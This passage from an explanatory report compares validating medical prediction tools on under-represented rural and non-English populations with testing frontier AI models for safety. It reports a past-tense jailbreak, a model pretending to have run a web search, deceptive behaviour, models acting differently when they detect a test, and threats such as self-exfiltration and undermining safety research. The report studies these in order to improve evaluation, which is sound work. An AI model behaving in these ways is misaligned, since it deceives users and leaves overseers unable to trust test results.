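Data from 500 local patients helped some agents but not others. The average score rose from 0.23 to 0.30 for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but fell from 0.27 to 0.25 for Autoresearch, a version of Codex instructed to test one change at a time.

The ranking of the agents was more stable than their scores. Codex and Autoresearch had the highest average scores over all 15 tasks, and they beat the other two agents on all five tasks where the population changed. A model that ranked patients well didn't always predict their risks accurately. On one task, two models had AUCs of 0.670 and 0.671, but their predicted risks were off by an average of 0.6 and 15.4 percentage points, respectively.

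The agents checked whether their models performed worse for some ages or for one sex in only six of 168 valid experiments. In all four tasks that involved predicting deaths in intensive care, every valid model did worst on the oldest third of patients. The AUC for that group was on average 0.065 to 0.084 lower than for the best age group. Simple baseline models had similar gaps, so the agents hadn't caused the problem, but a developer relying on their work would probably not have learned about it.

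The main reason may be that the agents' instructions named only one score to maximise. When Zhou and colleagues added calibration to the stated goal on one task, the average calibration error fell from 17.2 to 1.6 percentage points with no loss of AUC. A developer could ask for subgroup results in the same way. The main experiments used only one language model, Qwen3.8 Flash, and other models might check more often without being asked.

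### A study that could settle the question

None of this research tests the same medical systems on their source populations and then on a random sample of absent ones. Such a study could take 30 systems with known source scores and run them silently at 20 rural clinics whose patients are missing from the source data. The researchers would have to pick the clinics at random from a full list, since clinics that volunteered would tend to be the best equipped. Before seeing any outcomes, they would write down the score they expected from each system and how much worse than the clinic's own staff it could perform and still be acceptable.

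If the systems kept their source-test ranking at nearly every clinic, source tests would be a sound way to choose between them. If performance also dropped by a similar amount at each clinic, a new clinic could subtract the usual drop from a system's source score to get a fair estimate of how well it would work there. If the ranking reversed at several clinics, further testing on city patients could lead a new clinic to choose the wrong system.

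Even if the order held at all 20 clinics tested, it could still reverse in up to about 14% of similar clinics, at 95% confidence. With 60 clinics, that limit falls to about 5%. Each clinic would also need at least 100 patients with the outcome. If 5% of patients have it, each clinic would need 2,000 patients, which would take almost two years at 20 suitable patients a week.

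## Can rural and small clinics produce the evidence?

A study of 20 rural clinics would need outside money and staff. A small hospital that tests a system by itself may have too few patients and employees. The American Hospital Association's *Closing the Digital Divide* (2026) reports that many rural facilities lack, among other things, the patient volume, technical expertise and resources to adapt models built elsewhere. The US has about 2,000 rural hospitals. According to the National Academies, about 1,300 of them have critical access status, which limits them to 25 beds. If a 25-bed hospital were always full and its patients stayed three days on average, it would admit about 3,000 people a year.

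### Two rural hospitals in Tennessee

Brown, Malin and Davis (2026), in *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models*, tested whether that is enough. They studied a Middle Tennessee network of one urban academic hospital and two smaller ones in mostly rural areas. All three use the LACE+ index, which predicts whether a patient will die or have an unplanned readmission within 30 days of going home. They compared the scores with unplanned readmissions from August 2021 to December 2024, using each year's cases to recalibrate the score and the next year's to test the result.

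Recalibrating means correcting the predicted risks without rebuilding the model. The researchers used Platt's method, which fits a straight line between predicted and actual risk after converting both to log-odds (the logarithm of the odds):

log-odds of actual risk = α + β × log-odds of predicted risk

Here α is the calibration intercept and β is the calibration slope. Perfect calibration means α = 0 and β = 1. If the slope is 1 and the intercept is negative, the model overestimates everyone's risk. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too spread out. With α = −0.4 and β = 0.8, for example, patients with a predicted risk of 2% have a real risk of 2.9%, and those with a predicted risk of 40% have a real risk of 33%. A hospital can use α and β to correct each prediction, but it needs enough cases to estimate both numbers.

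| | Urban hospital | Rural hospital 1 | Rural hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases needed to recalibrate | about 14,200 | 16,461 | 15,299 |
| Cases available, yearly average for 2021–2023 | 42,303 | 3,187 | 905 |
| Cases in 2024 | 46,135 | 4,673 | 1,584 |
| AUC | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

At the 2024 rate, the first rural hospital would need three and a half years to collect enough cases, and the second would need almost ten. By then the correction could be out of date, as EuroSCORE's predictions were.

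The numbers in the first row come from statistical guidelines and depend on how precisely the hospital wants to know the intercept and slope, so a hospital could reasonably settle for less. Precision improves with the square root of the number of cases, so accepting intervals twice as wide should cut the requirement by about three-quarters, to roughly 4,100 and 3,800 cases. The first rural hospital had that many in 2024 alone. If 10% of patients were readmitted, even the second hospital would have seen about 158 readmissions that year, which is within the rule of thumb of 100 to 200 for a basic test. A small hospital can therefore detect that a score is badly wrong well before it has enough cases to correct the score precisely.

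Brown and colleagues tried four corrections:

- **The urban hospital's correction.** It worked worse at both rural hospitals than at the urban one.
- **One correction from all three hospitals' cases.** This came out almost the same as the urban correction, because 88% to 97% of the cases each year were urban. Platt's method gives every patient equal weight, so the rural patients hardly moved the line.
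- **A local correction from each hospital's own cases.** Calibration got closer to ideal at the rural hospitals, but it also varied more.
- **A local correction after oversampling.** The researchers drew the same patients repeatedly until each hospital had the required number. This worked at the first rural hospital but not at the second, where they suspect that so much copying made the correction overfit.

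On average, each patient would have to appear about five times in the first rural hospital's data and 17 times in the second's. Copies add no information about the population, so it isn't clear why they would help. With only three year-to-year comparisons, the success at the first hospital may have been luck.

None of these corrections changes how a model ranks patients. The second rural hospital's AUC of 0.56 is barely better than chance, so even a perfectly recalibrated score would give most patients there nearly the same risk. That hospital might do better to drop the score, and it has enough data to make that decision.

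### Synthetic patients for small intensive care units

The researchers wanted to know whether synthetic patients could make up the shortfall. They didn't have all the LACE+ inputs from Tennessee, so they used records from intensive care units at 208 American hospitals. Within each region, they grouped hospitals by size to imitate a network with one main site and three smaller ones. They used the main site's 2014 patients to build a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, recalibrated it in several ways on 2014 patients, and tested it on 2015 patients.

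The table covers the four smaller sites that had too few cases. It shows how far the measured intercept (α) and slope (β) are from their ideal values of 0 and 1, calculated as √(α² + (β − 1)²), so lower is better.

| Site | Cases available / needed | Main site's correction | All sites pooled | Own cases | Own cases, oversampled | Own cases plus best synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northeast, three sites | 1,158–1,842 / 3,555–4,645 | 0.90, 1.07, 0.98 | 0.51, 0.61, 0.60 | 0.21, 0.20, 0.50 | 0.23, 0.22, 0.52 | 0.32, 0.31, 0.53 |
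| South, smallest site | 3,242 / 5,787 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.39 |

These figures give little support to Brown and colleagues' conclusion that synthetic data from neural networks improved calibration most. In the South, synthetic data beat the site's own cases, but simple pooling beat both. In the Northeast, the sites' own cases did at least as well without synthetic ones, although a mix of synthetic and copied patients did best at the smallest site. In a second version with randomly chosen individual hospitals, the best generator trained on all sites' data was slightly ahead of the other methods at three of the six smaller sites and behind at the other three.

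The southern site had the most cases of the four, but using them made its calibration much worse. The three northeastern sites had fewer cases and gained a lot from using them. The results differed because the main site's correction already worked well in the South but badly in the Northeast. A small site therefore has to consider how wrong the borrowed correction is, as well as how many cases it has.

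The simulation has other limits. Each site combined several hospitals, so even the smallest had more patients than many rural hospitals would have. The northeastern sites had too few patients to test the result reliably. The best generators needed records from every site, which privacy law may prevent hospitals from sharing.

### Partial pooling between similar clinics

A clinic doesn't have to choose between its own data and everyone else's. Partial pooling, which Brown and colleagues didn't test, takes a weighted average of the two:

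clinic's estimate = w × own result + (1 − w) × group average

w = spread² / (spread² + sampling error²)

The spread is the standard deviation of the true rates across clinics, and the sampling error is the uncertainty in this clinic's own result. A clinic with few patients has a large sampling error, so its estimate moves most of the way to the group's, while the estimate for a clinic with many patients stays close to that clinic's own result.

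Suppose ten rural clinics use the system that predicts emergency admissions, and each looks at patients with a predicted risk of 10%. Across the group, 14% of these patients go to hospital, and the clinics' true rates have a spread of 2 percentage points. The farming-county clinic has 100 such patients, and 20 of them go to hospital. Its sampling error is about 3.5 points, so w is 4 / (4 + 12) = 0.25, and its estimate is:

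0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 14% = 15.5%

If it had 1,000 such patients and the same 20% went to hospital, w would be 0.77 and the estimate 18.6%.

Partial pooling makes estimates more accurate for most clinics but can make them less accurate for a clinic that really is different from the group. This table gives the typical error of each method, in percentage points, for a clinic with 100 such patients, assuming the group average is known exactly.

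| Clinic's true rate | Own data only | Group average only | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14%, same as the group | 3.5 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 16% | 3.7 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 20% | 4.0 | 6.0 | 4.6 |

In the last row, the clinic would have had a slightly more accurate estimate from its own data alone. The error is also nearly always in the same direction, so the clinic keeps underestimating its patients' risk. The clinic can't tell from 100 patients which row it is in. A clinic with a true rate of 14% would see 20 or more admissions about 6% of the time, so at least one of ten such clinics would see that many nearly half the time.

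The method therefore depends on grouping clinics that are alike, and "rural" may be too broad a category. In Tennessee, the AUC was 0.68 and 0.56 at the two rural hospitals and 0.63 at the urban one. Grouping clinics by distance to an emergency department, main local industry or available laboratory tests might work better. The evaluator also has to estimate the spread between clinics, which is hard with only a few of them. If the estimate is too small, the method pulls an unusual clinic's result even further towards the average.

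### How many hospitals test their tools

Many hospitals already skip local testing. According to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, a 2025 study led by its researcher Paige Nong found that about 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested their models for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that testing was more common at hospitals that had higher profit margins, belonged to larger systems, or built their own models. Nong told reporters that rural hospitals and others with fewer resources buy models "off the shelf" that may suit a very different population from their own.

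That study used survey answers from 2023. ASTP/ONC, the federal health-technology office that wrote the model-card rule, published the 2024 results in September 2025. By then 71% of hospitals used predictive AI. Among these, the share that had tested all or most of their models rose from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias. The averages conceal large differences:

| Hospitals that use predictive AI, 2024 | Tested for accuracy | Tested for bias | Monitored after launch |
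|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Over 400 beds | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Under 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |

The widest gap is between independent hospitals and those in a system, and it is growing. From 2023 to 2024, accuracy testing rose from 66% to 76% at hospitals in a system and fell from 44% to 41% at independent hospitals. *Hospital market concentration and hospital adoption of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (Chen and Yan, 2026) found a similar pattern in the use of AI but did not cover testing. After adjustment for size, staffing and other traits, hospitals in a system were 31 to 40 percentage points more likely to use each of three kinds of AI both inside and outside their record systems. Rural and urban hospitals did not differ significantly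 on the same measures. Being rural may therefore matter less than having no other hospitals to share staff and software with.

The rural figure of 60% probably overstates how often anyone tests a tool on rural patients. The survey question covered tests on data from "your hospital or health system", so a rural hospital in a network like Tennessee's could truthfully answer yes even if nine-tenths of the test patients came from the city. Only about half of hospitals responded, and 15% of those that used predictive AI didn't know whether anyone had tested it for accuracy.

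Money is part of the explanation, although the evidence for this is weak. Advisory Board (2025) cites a market-research survey of 182 hospital leaders in which small hospitals planned to spend a median of 2.3% of their IT quality or safety budgets on governing AI, compared with 6.8% at large systems. Small hospitals also have smaller budgets.

### Who should do the testing

A local test can take a lot of work. If a clinic needs outcomes for 2,000 patients and staff spend 15 minutes finding each patient's outcome, collecting the data takes 500 hours, about a quarter of a full-time job for a year, before anyone analyses it. Several proposals would move some of this work elsewhere.

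One option is to make vendors produce the evidence. In a letter to the US health department, the National Rural Health Association (2026) asked for mandatory validation on representative rural data before large-scale deployment. A vendor can spread the cost over all its customers, though it will probably recover the money through its prices. But the vendor gains from a good result, and if it chooses the test sites, it may pick the best-equipped rural hospitals. Federal model cards are also ending, so the buyer may not see the details of the validation.

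Regional networks already have shared records and analysts, so testing through them costs relatively little. They could also use partial pooling, with the largest hospital doing the calculations for the smaller ones. In Tennessee, however, belonging to a network didn't solve the problem, because urban patients far outnumbered the rest. Networks also leave out independent hospitals, which test least.

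A shared testing laboratory could serve those hospitals. The National Rural Health Association wants the government to recognise accredited evaluators and to consider "Rural AI Centers of Excellence", where researchers would test tools in rural workflows. A laboratory has to pay for specialists and data agreements before it tests anything, and if it charges hospitals, the poorest will stay away. Testing only on stored records would also miss problems like the undarkened rooms in Thai clinics or the slow software in Nairobi.

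State governments could instead test tools when they buy them. *Making Rural Communities Visible in Artificial Intelligence Through Rural Proofing in Kansas*, a June 2026 memo from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes that Kansas agencies review high-impact AI before they buy, renew or expand it. Reviewers would ask whether the tool works reliably in rural settings, whether there is enough rural data to validate it, and whether it treats low use of services as low need, which could be a problem in the farming county, where distance may keep ill people at home. Vendors would have to explain how their tools perform in rural settings, and public universities would help with evaluation.

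State agencies and universities would bear the cost of the review, and the Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that rural organisations would need time and funding to take part. The review would apply to state-run health and social programmes, so it wouldn't automatically cover a tool that a private hospital buys. A review can also show that rural data are missing without producing any of that data.

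*Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* (Runquist, 2026) is addressed to hospital leaders and includes a tiered approach for small and safety-net systems, a checklist to complete before buying a tool, and sample contract clauses. The checklist and clauses cost little beyond staff time and legal advice. The tiers can make the work manageable for a hospital with no data scientist, but they don't give it more outcome data. The paper focuses on racial bias, where the evidence mostly concerns Black patients, so a hospital would have to add its own questions about distance, equipment and farm work.

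These proposals could work together. Clinics are best placed to find out what happened to their patients. A university or network could analyse results from many similar clinics, and a state could require vendors to supply the scores. The federation suggests Kansas could use the federal Rural Health Transformation Program. If states spent 1% of the programme's $50 billion on testing, the $500 million would provide about $50,000 a year for five years to each of the 2,000 rural hospitals. At $40 an hour, 500 hours of follow-up would cost $20,000, leaving $30,000 per hospital for shared analysts. Rural clinics that aren't hospitals would also need a share.

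## Predicting how frontier models behave in situations nobody has tested

Unlike a rural clinic, which knows who its patients are, a company that releases a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) can't list everyone who will use it or everything they will ask it to do. Before release, the company tests how the model responds to situations its staff have thought of, such as a request for help with a crime, and trains it on similar situations. If nobody thought of a situation when writing the tests, it is probably missing from the training too, much as farm workers are missing from both the city hospital's training data and its test data.

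The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between a model's test results before release and its behaviour in use an "evaluation gap", and gives several reasons for it. A model can sometimes answer multiple-choice questions by using a shortcut, so its score overstates its ability. A good score can also hide faults that appear only in use. In one study, language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. Testers also can't anticipate everything users will try. For example, some models that refuse a harmful request will answer it if the user puts it in the past tense.

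### How much a clean result can establish

Laboratories often report that testers tried to make a model do something harmful and rarely or never succeeded. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, sets out three conditions that have to hold before anyone can apply such a result to real use:

- There are enough tests to detect failures at the rate that matters.
- The test requests resemble those that users will make.
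- The model's good behaviour carries over to other wordings and methods of attack, so it isn't just refusing phrases it has learned to refuse.

The first condition is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a model fails on a share p of requests like those in the test. If the tests are independent, the chance that it passes all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence:

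highest failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

If a model has no failures in 3,000 tests, its failure rate could still be as high as about 0.1%. At that rate, a billion conversations with the model would include a million failures.

Even that limit depends on the billion conversations resembling the tests. If 2% of them are of a kind that no test covered, and the model fails in 10% of those, there could be about three million failures, two million of them in that untested 2%.

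Kaur also calculates how often a model with a given failure rate would pass every test:

| True failure rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | < 0.1% | < 0.1% | < 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | < 0.1% | < 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | < 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 tests, and the largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100. Both are big enough to catch failures that happen 1% of the time. But a model that fails once in 10,000 requests would probably get a clean result on either one.

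Kaur disagrees with critics who consider such tests nearly worthless. If a model fails either 1% or 0.5% of the time, passing all 520 requests multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result multiplies those odds by only 1.3. Comparing two models takes more requests. A laboratory needs about 3,700 per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, and none of the eight suites contains that many.

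The number of tests can also overstate the evidence, because testers often write many variations on one template, and a model that passes one is likely to pass the others. With 25 variations per template and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, 3,000 tests provide roughly as much information as 880 independent ones, which raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.1% to about 0.34%.

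For the second condition, Kaur compared requests from AdvBench and another suite, HarmBench, with 9,089 real requests from a public collection of chatbot conversations. By two measures of textual similarity, the test requests were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real ones. Some difference is inevitable, because most users don't ask for help with crimes. The comparison also doesn't measure how closely the tests resemble real attacks, since Kaur knows of no large public collection of such attacks.

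For rare failures, a skilled search can provide more evidence than thousands of fixed requests. Suppose a team of testers can break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails to break a particular model, the odds that it is acceptable rise ninefold. If unsafe models failed on 0.1% of fixed requests and acceptable ones on 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 requests without a failure to provide the same evidence. But the 90% is an assumption until someone tests the team on a model known to be unsafe, and Kaur writes that almost no laboratory reports that figure. It also applies only to the kinds of failure the team knows how to look for, so a team that speaks no Hausa could have an excellent record in English and still find no failures in Hausa.

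### Replaying real conversations

Developers can get closer to meeting the second condition by taking their test requests from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed. Cut each one off just after a message from the user.
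2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Use an automated audit to search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before, and add any to the list of known ones.
4. Write fixed grading instructions for each kind, and have an AI grader measure how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model, and compare the result with the forecast.

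The last step makes this more like a silent trial than an ordinary safety test, because the developer finds out whether its estimate was right. Replayed conversations are also harder for a model to recognise as a test.

Williams and colleagues studied four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content and deceiving users about tool use. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the results, although they had improved the method after that model's release. For the three earlier models, they worked out afterwards what the method would have predicted.

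When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the replay predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time. A conventional test, made up of real requests that had caused earlier models to misbehave, was right 54% of the time, little better than chance. The conventional test covered only some of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Across all 20, the replay was right 84% of the time.

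The replay was less accurate at predicting the rates themselves. Its forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate. For GPT-5.4, they were closer than a forecast of no change for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and were no better on average. They were closer for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay was therefore more useful when rates changed, which is when forecasts matter most, but otherwise a developer would do about as well by reusing the previous figures.

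The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The main cause seems to have been a mismatch between the replay system and the live one. They estimate that without such mismatches the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The audit in step 3 did work on this behaviour, and would have found it before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. But this is a single success with a fairly common fault, so it is little evidence of how well the audit would find a rare one.

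### When the model can act

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model can edit files or send messages. If the new model acts on live systems, it could cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees.

A judge model compared the real ending of a task with a simulated one and picked the one it judged to be real. When the simulator had no extra help, the judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the record of the original task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

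This test measures realism, and a realistic simulation can still give a poor forecast. The simulator and the judge both ran on GPT-5.4, so a stronger judge might have detected differences that this one missed.

### A public substitute for private conversations

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors got free access to older OpenAI models in return for sharing their chats. They replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three models. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. In 64% of comparisons between two models, they correctly predicted which would misbehave less often.

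That is useful for an outsider who would otherwise have nothing. But WildChat came from users of OpenAI's models, and the researchers checked it only against later ChatGPT use, so they don't know whether it would work as well for another company's models.

### People and uses missing from past conversations

A replay can include only people who used the earlier model, and only things they asked of it. The OpenAI team also left out conversations with attached files, temporary chats, business accounts, users who hadn't let the company use their data to improve models, and all use through other companies' software. A clinic whose record system sends questions to an OpenAI model would therefore be an absent population, even if it had done so for years.

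Other people are missing from past conversations because the earlier model worked badly for them. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) reports that most languages in which models score poorly on a standard knowledge test appear in chatbot conversations less than a hundredth as often as English. Use starts to rise only once the score reaches about 65%. If a new model is the first to work well in some language, there will be few past conversations in that language to replay.

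Suppose a language accounts for one in 1,000 conversations. A replay of 100,000 logged conversations includes about 100 in that language, and even if the model fails in none of them, its true failure rate in that language could still be 3%. A company with hundreds of millions of users can solve this by drawing extra conversations in that language from its logs, then reweighting the results to estimate the overall failure rate. Few rural clinics could find extra patients so easily. But even the company can't do this if its logs contain nobody who speaks the language, or nobody who uses the model to manage insulin doses.

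When a model first learns to operate a computer by itself, users of every kind start giving it tasks that no earlier conversation contains. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about such sudden changes. Replaying past conversations can also miss rare disasters. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. The researchers would keep using conventional stress tests for such cases.

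### Whether safe behaviour carries over to other languages

Language is the easiest of these gaps to study, because researchers can translate a test and run it again. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), researchers gave 75 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download. It gave no unsafe answers in English, which by the formula above means a failure rate of at most about 4%. In Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, it gave 35 unsafe answers to 375 requests, or 9.3%. The rate was above 4% in each language, so the English limit would have been wrong for all five. Another small model judged the answers, however, and it may have made more mistakes outside English.

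Larger models often show smaller gaps. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), government AI institutes from several countries tested two mid-sized models in ten languages. Safety was usually a little worse outside English, but within about 10% to 15% of the English result. The institutes also found that translating the requests literally isn't enough, because a request can lose its meaning or its harmfulness in another culture.

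*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) scores 14 models on a test in English and on the same test across four languages, including English. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect scores on both. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.65 in English to 0.53 overall, which implies about 0.49 in the other three languages. The perfect scores are encouraging, but those models could still differ slightly between languages in ways the test is too easy to detect.

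A harder test, *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), did find differences among frontier models. It covers ten models in ten languages, with requests adapted to particular countries. Attacks succeeded 34.5% of the time in English and 57.0% in Arabic. The researchers can't tell how much of the difference comes from the language and how much from the country-specific content. They found that a model's general knowledge in a language is a poor guide to its safety there. After they removed the average differences between models and between languages, knowledge scores and attack success had almost no correlation (−0.03).

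### A medical test in Hausa

The tests above mostly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. But someone who asks how to treat a feverish child needs a correct answer, not a refusal. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) measured correctness in English and in Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in northern Nigeria and the Sahel.

The test had 12 questions in each language, four each on malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis. For each disease, one question asked about the standard treatment, one described an emergency, one invited the model to approve something dangerous, and one asked about a traditional remedy. In one question of the third type, a tuberculosis patient who feels well after two months asks whether to stop treatment. Stopping that early can lead to drug-resistant disease.

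Five of the six models were small enough to run offline on an ordinary computer, as a clinic with poor connectivity might do. Developers had tuned two of these for medicine. The sixth was a frontier model from Google's Gemini family. Two fluent Hausa speakers independently scored all 128 answers against Nigerian treatment guidelines, giving 2 for a correct answer, 1 for a partial one, 0 for a wrong or unintelligible one and −1 for a harmful one.

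| Models | Average score, English | Average score, Hausa | Harmful answers, English | Harmful answers, Hausa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five local models | 1.57 | −0.03 | 5% | 38% |
| Frontier model | 2.00 | 1.75 | 0% | 0% |

The medical models did no better in Hausa than the general ones, and often did worse. One timed out on most Hausa questions. A general model sometimes answered in Swahili, an unrelated language.

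The 38% is uncertain because the two raters disagreed about harm on 22 answers, most of them garbled or evasive replies to an emergency. One rater counted these as harmful because the patient wouldn't learn to seek urgent care, and the other didn't. The researchers then decided to count such replies as harmful only in emergencies, which lowered the figure to 25%. The raters agreed much more on correctness, although the second rater put the local models' Hausa average at 0.18 instead of −0.03.

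Oladimeji and colleagues also acknowledge that they studied one pair of languages and few questions, that neither rater had clinical training, and that one Hausa question used a Yoruba word that confused the models. They report losing some of the frontier model's answers to technical errors, which looks like a more serious problem than they suggest. The five local models answered 24 questions each, which accounts for 120 of the 128 answers and leaves eight for the frontier model. The averages for each disease are consistent with all eight being about tuberculosis, four in each language.

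Finding no harmful answers out of four is compatible with a true rate of up to 53%, so very little evidence supports the researchers' conclusion that a frontier model can handle these questions in Hausa. The fall in the local models' scores is much better supported, since it comes from about 60 answers in each language and appeared for all three diseases. Testing those models in English would have missed the fall, and so would testing a good frontier model in Hausa, so a clinic has to test the model it will run, in the language its patients speak.

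### What system cards disclose

A clinic that can't run such a test might look at the laboratory's system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, lists the languages in its main test of harmful requests: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Hausa isn't among them. According to the card, the quality of the model's output also varies by language.

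The main result is that, across all seven languages combined, 94.67% of the model's responses to harmful requests were harmless when developers used it directly, without instructions of their own. If each language had the same number of requests, that average could come from 96.3% in six languages and 85% in the seventh. On a test of general knowledge, the same model averaged 94.0% across 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. *XL-SafetyBench* suggests that a clinic shouldn't infer much about safety from a knowledge score.

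On Anthropic's chat site, where the company adds safety instructions, 99.53% of responses were harmless. Without those instructions, the failure rate was about 11 times as high, although Anthropic grades strictly and left its additional safeguards out of both tests. A company that builds a patient helpline on the model can't assume that the chat site's figure applies to its product.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, says of its alignment tests that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It adds that error rates on its deliberately difficult requests don't represent average use. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. That is evidence of how Astra behaves on the kind of work OpenAI's staff do,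 and a hospital's programmers may give it quite different tasks.

In a preliminary review of nine public documents from frontier developers, Kaur found only one result for which the developer gave the exact numbers of both failures and tests. Without those numbers, nobody outside the company can calculate even the simple limit of 3 / n.

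## Where the comparison with medical AI holds and where it fails

A frontier developer and the farming-county clinic both have to judge how a system will behave on cases its tests left out. Some lessons from medicine carry over directly, but others depend on conditions that frontier models may not meet, because these models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, can act on the world themselves, and might cause irreversible damage.

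### Three shared weaknesses

Both fields test on cases that are easy to get. Medical developers use public image collections and the records of large hospitals. Frontier developers use published sets of harmful requests, conversations with their own earlier models, and their own staff's coding tasks. The frontier samples are much larger and more varied, so they probably leave out fewer kinds of people. But their size doesn't help anyone they still leave out, such as the business customers missing from OpenAI's replayed conversations.

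In both fields, an average can also hide a badly served group. This happened with the intensive-care model tested in Amsterdam, and it could be happening with Anthropic's combined safety score for seven languages. Anthropic could reveal any such gap by publishing a separate score for each language, but a hospital that never recorded which patients work on farms can't calculate a separate figure for them.

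Finally, the people most exposed to an untested system are often the least able to test it. Independent US hospitals, for example, test their predictive models much less often than hospitals in larger systems. A clinic whose patients speak Hausa is in a similar position with a language model, although it can get results sooner than a clinic testing a risk score, which has to wait for patient outcomes. It can write 100 questions whose answers are in national treatment guidelines and grade the replies within days, but it still needs graders who know both Hausa and medicine.

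### Listing patients and listing situations

An evaluator could, in principle, list every resident of the farming county and test the system on a random sample of them. Nobody can list all the situations in which a frontier model might be used, because users keep inventing new ones and each new ability makes new tasks possible. The usual margins of error don't cover situations that have yet to occur.

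A developer can instead try to list the threats that matter most. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) names eight ways in which a misaligned model (roughly, one that acts against its developer's intentions) could contribute to a catastrophe. They include undermining safety research and copying itself out of the company's control. One of the report's main claims is that this list is sufficient.

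In *Anthropic Risk Report*, newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's handling of eight listed threats is good evidence of how it would handle unexpected ones only if the list works like a held-out test set, meaning that Anthropic didn't plan its safeguards around those eight. If it did, Anthropic is like a medical AI developer who tests a model on the same patients it was trained on.

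An outside reviewer could get closer to a held-out test by writing 20 new threats after the company has finalized its safeguards. If the safeguards would stop all 20, up to about 14% of similar threats could still get through, at 95% confidence. But the reviewer can include only threats that someone has thought of.

This difference from medicine is partly one of degree. The clinic's list is also incomplete if the sickest people never reach the clinic or nobody records pesticide exposure. Once a model is in use, its developer can sample real conversations at random, but can't sample a new kind of task in advance. Hospitals occasionally face the same problem, as they did with COVID-19, but a frontier developer faces it whenever a model learns to do something new.

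### When a model recognises a test

A patient's illness doesn't depend on whether someone is evaluating the prediction. A frontier model's behaviour might, because the signs of a test are part of its input. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define a measure of this effect for any given behaviour:

evaluation differential = rate under test-like conditions − rate in ordinary use

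The test rate and the rate in use have to come from the same tasks. Suppose a model acts deceptively in 5% of test cases, and its developer says the rate in use is at most 10%. With a hypothetical differential (test rate minus rate in use) of −20 percentage points, the rate in use would be 5% + 20% = 25%, and the developer would be wrong.

Vishwarupe and colleagues also prove that an average over both conditions can't reveal the differential. One model might behave well in every test-like case and badly in every real one, while another behaves well half the time in both. If an evaluator pools equal numbers of test-like and real cases, both models score 50%. A score from tests alone is even less informative about ordinary use, just as the city hospital's score was uninformative about the untested fifth of users.

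How much this matters depends on what the developer claims:

| Type of claim | Example | What remains if behaviour differs in use |
|---|---|---|
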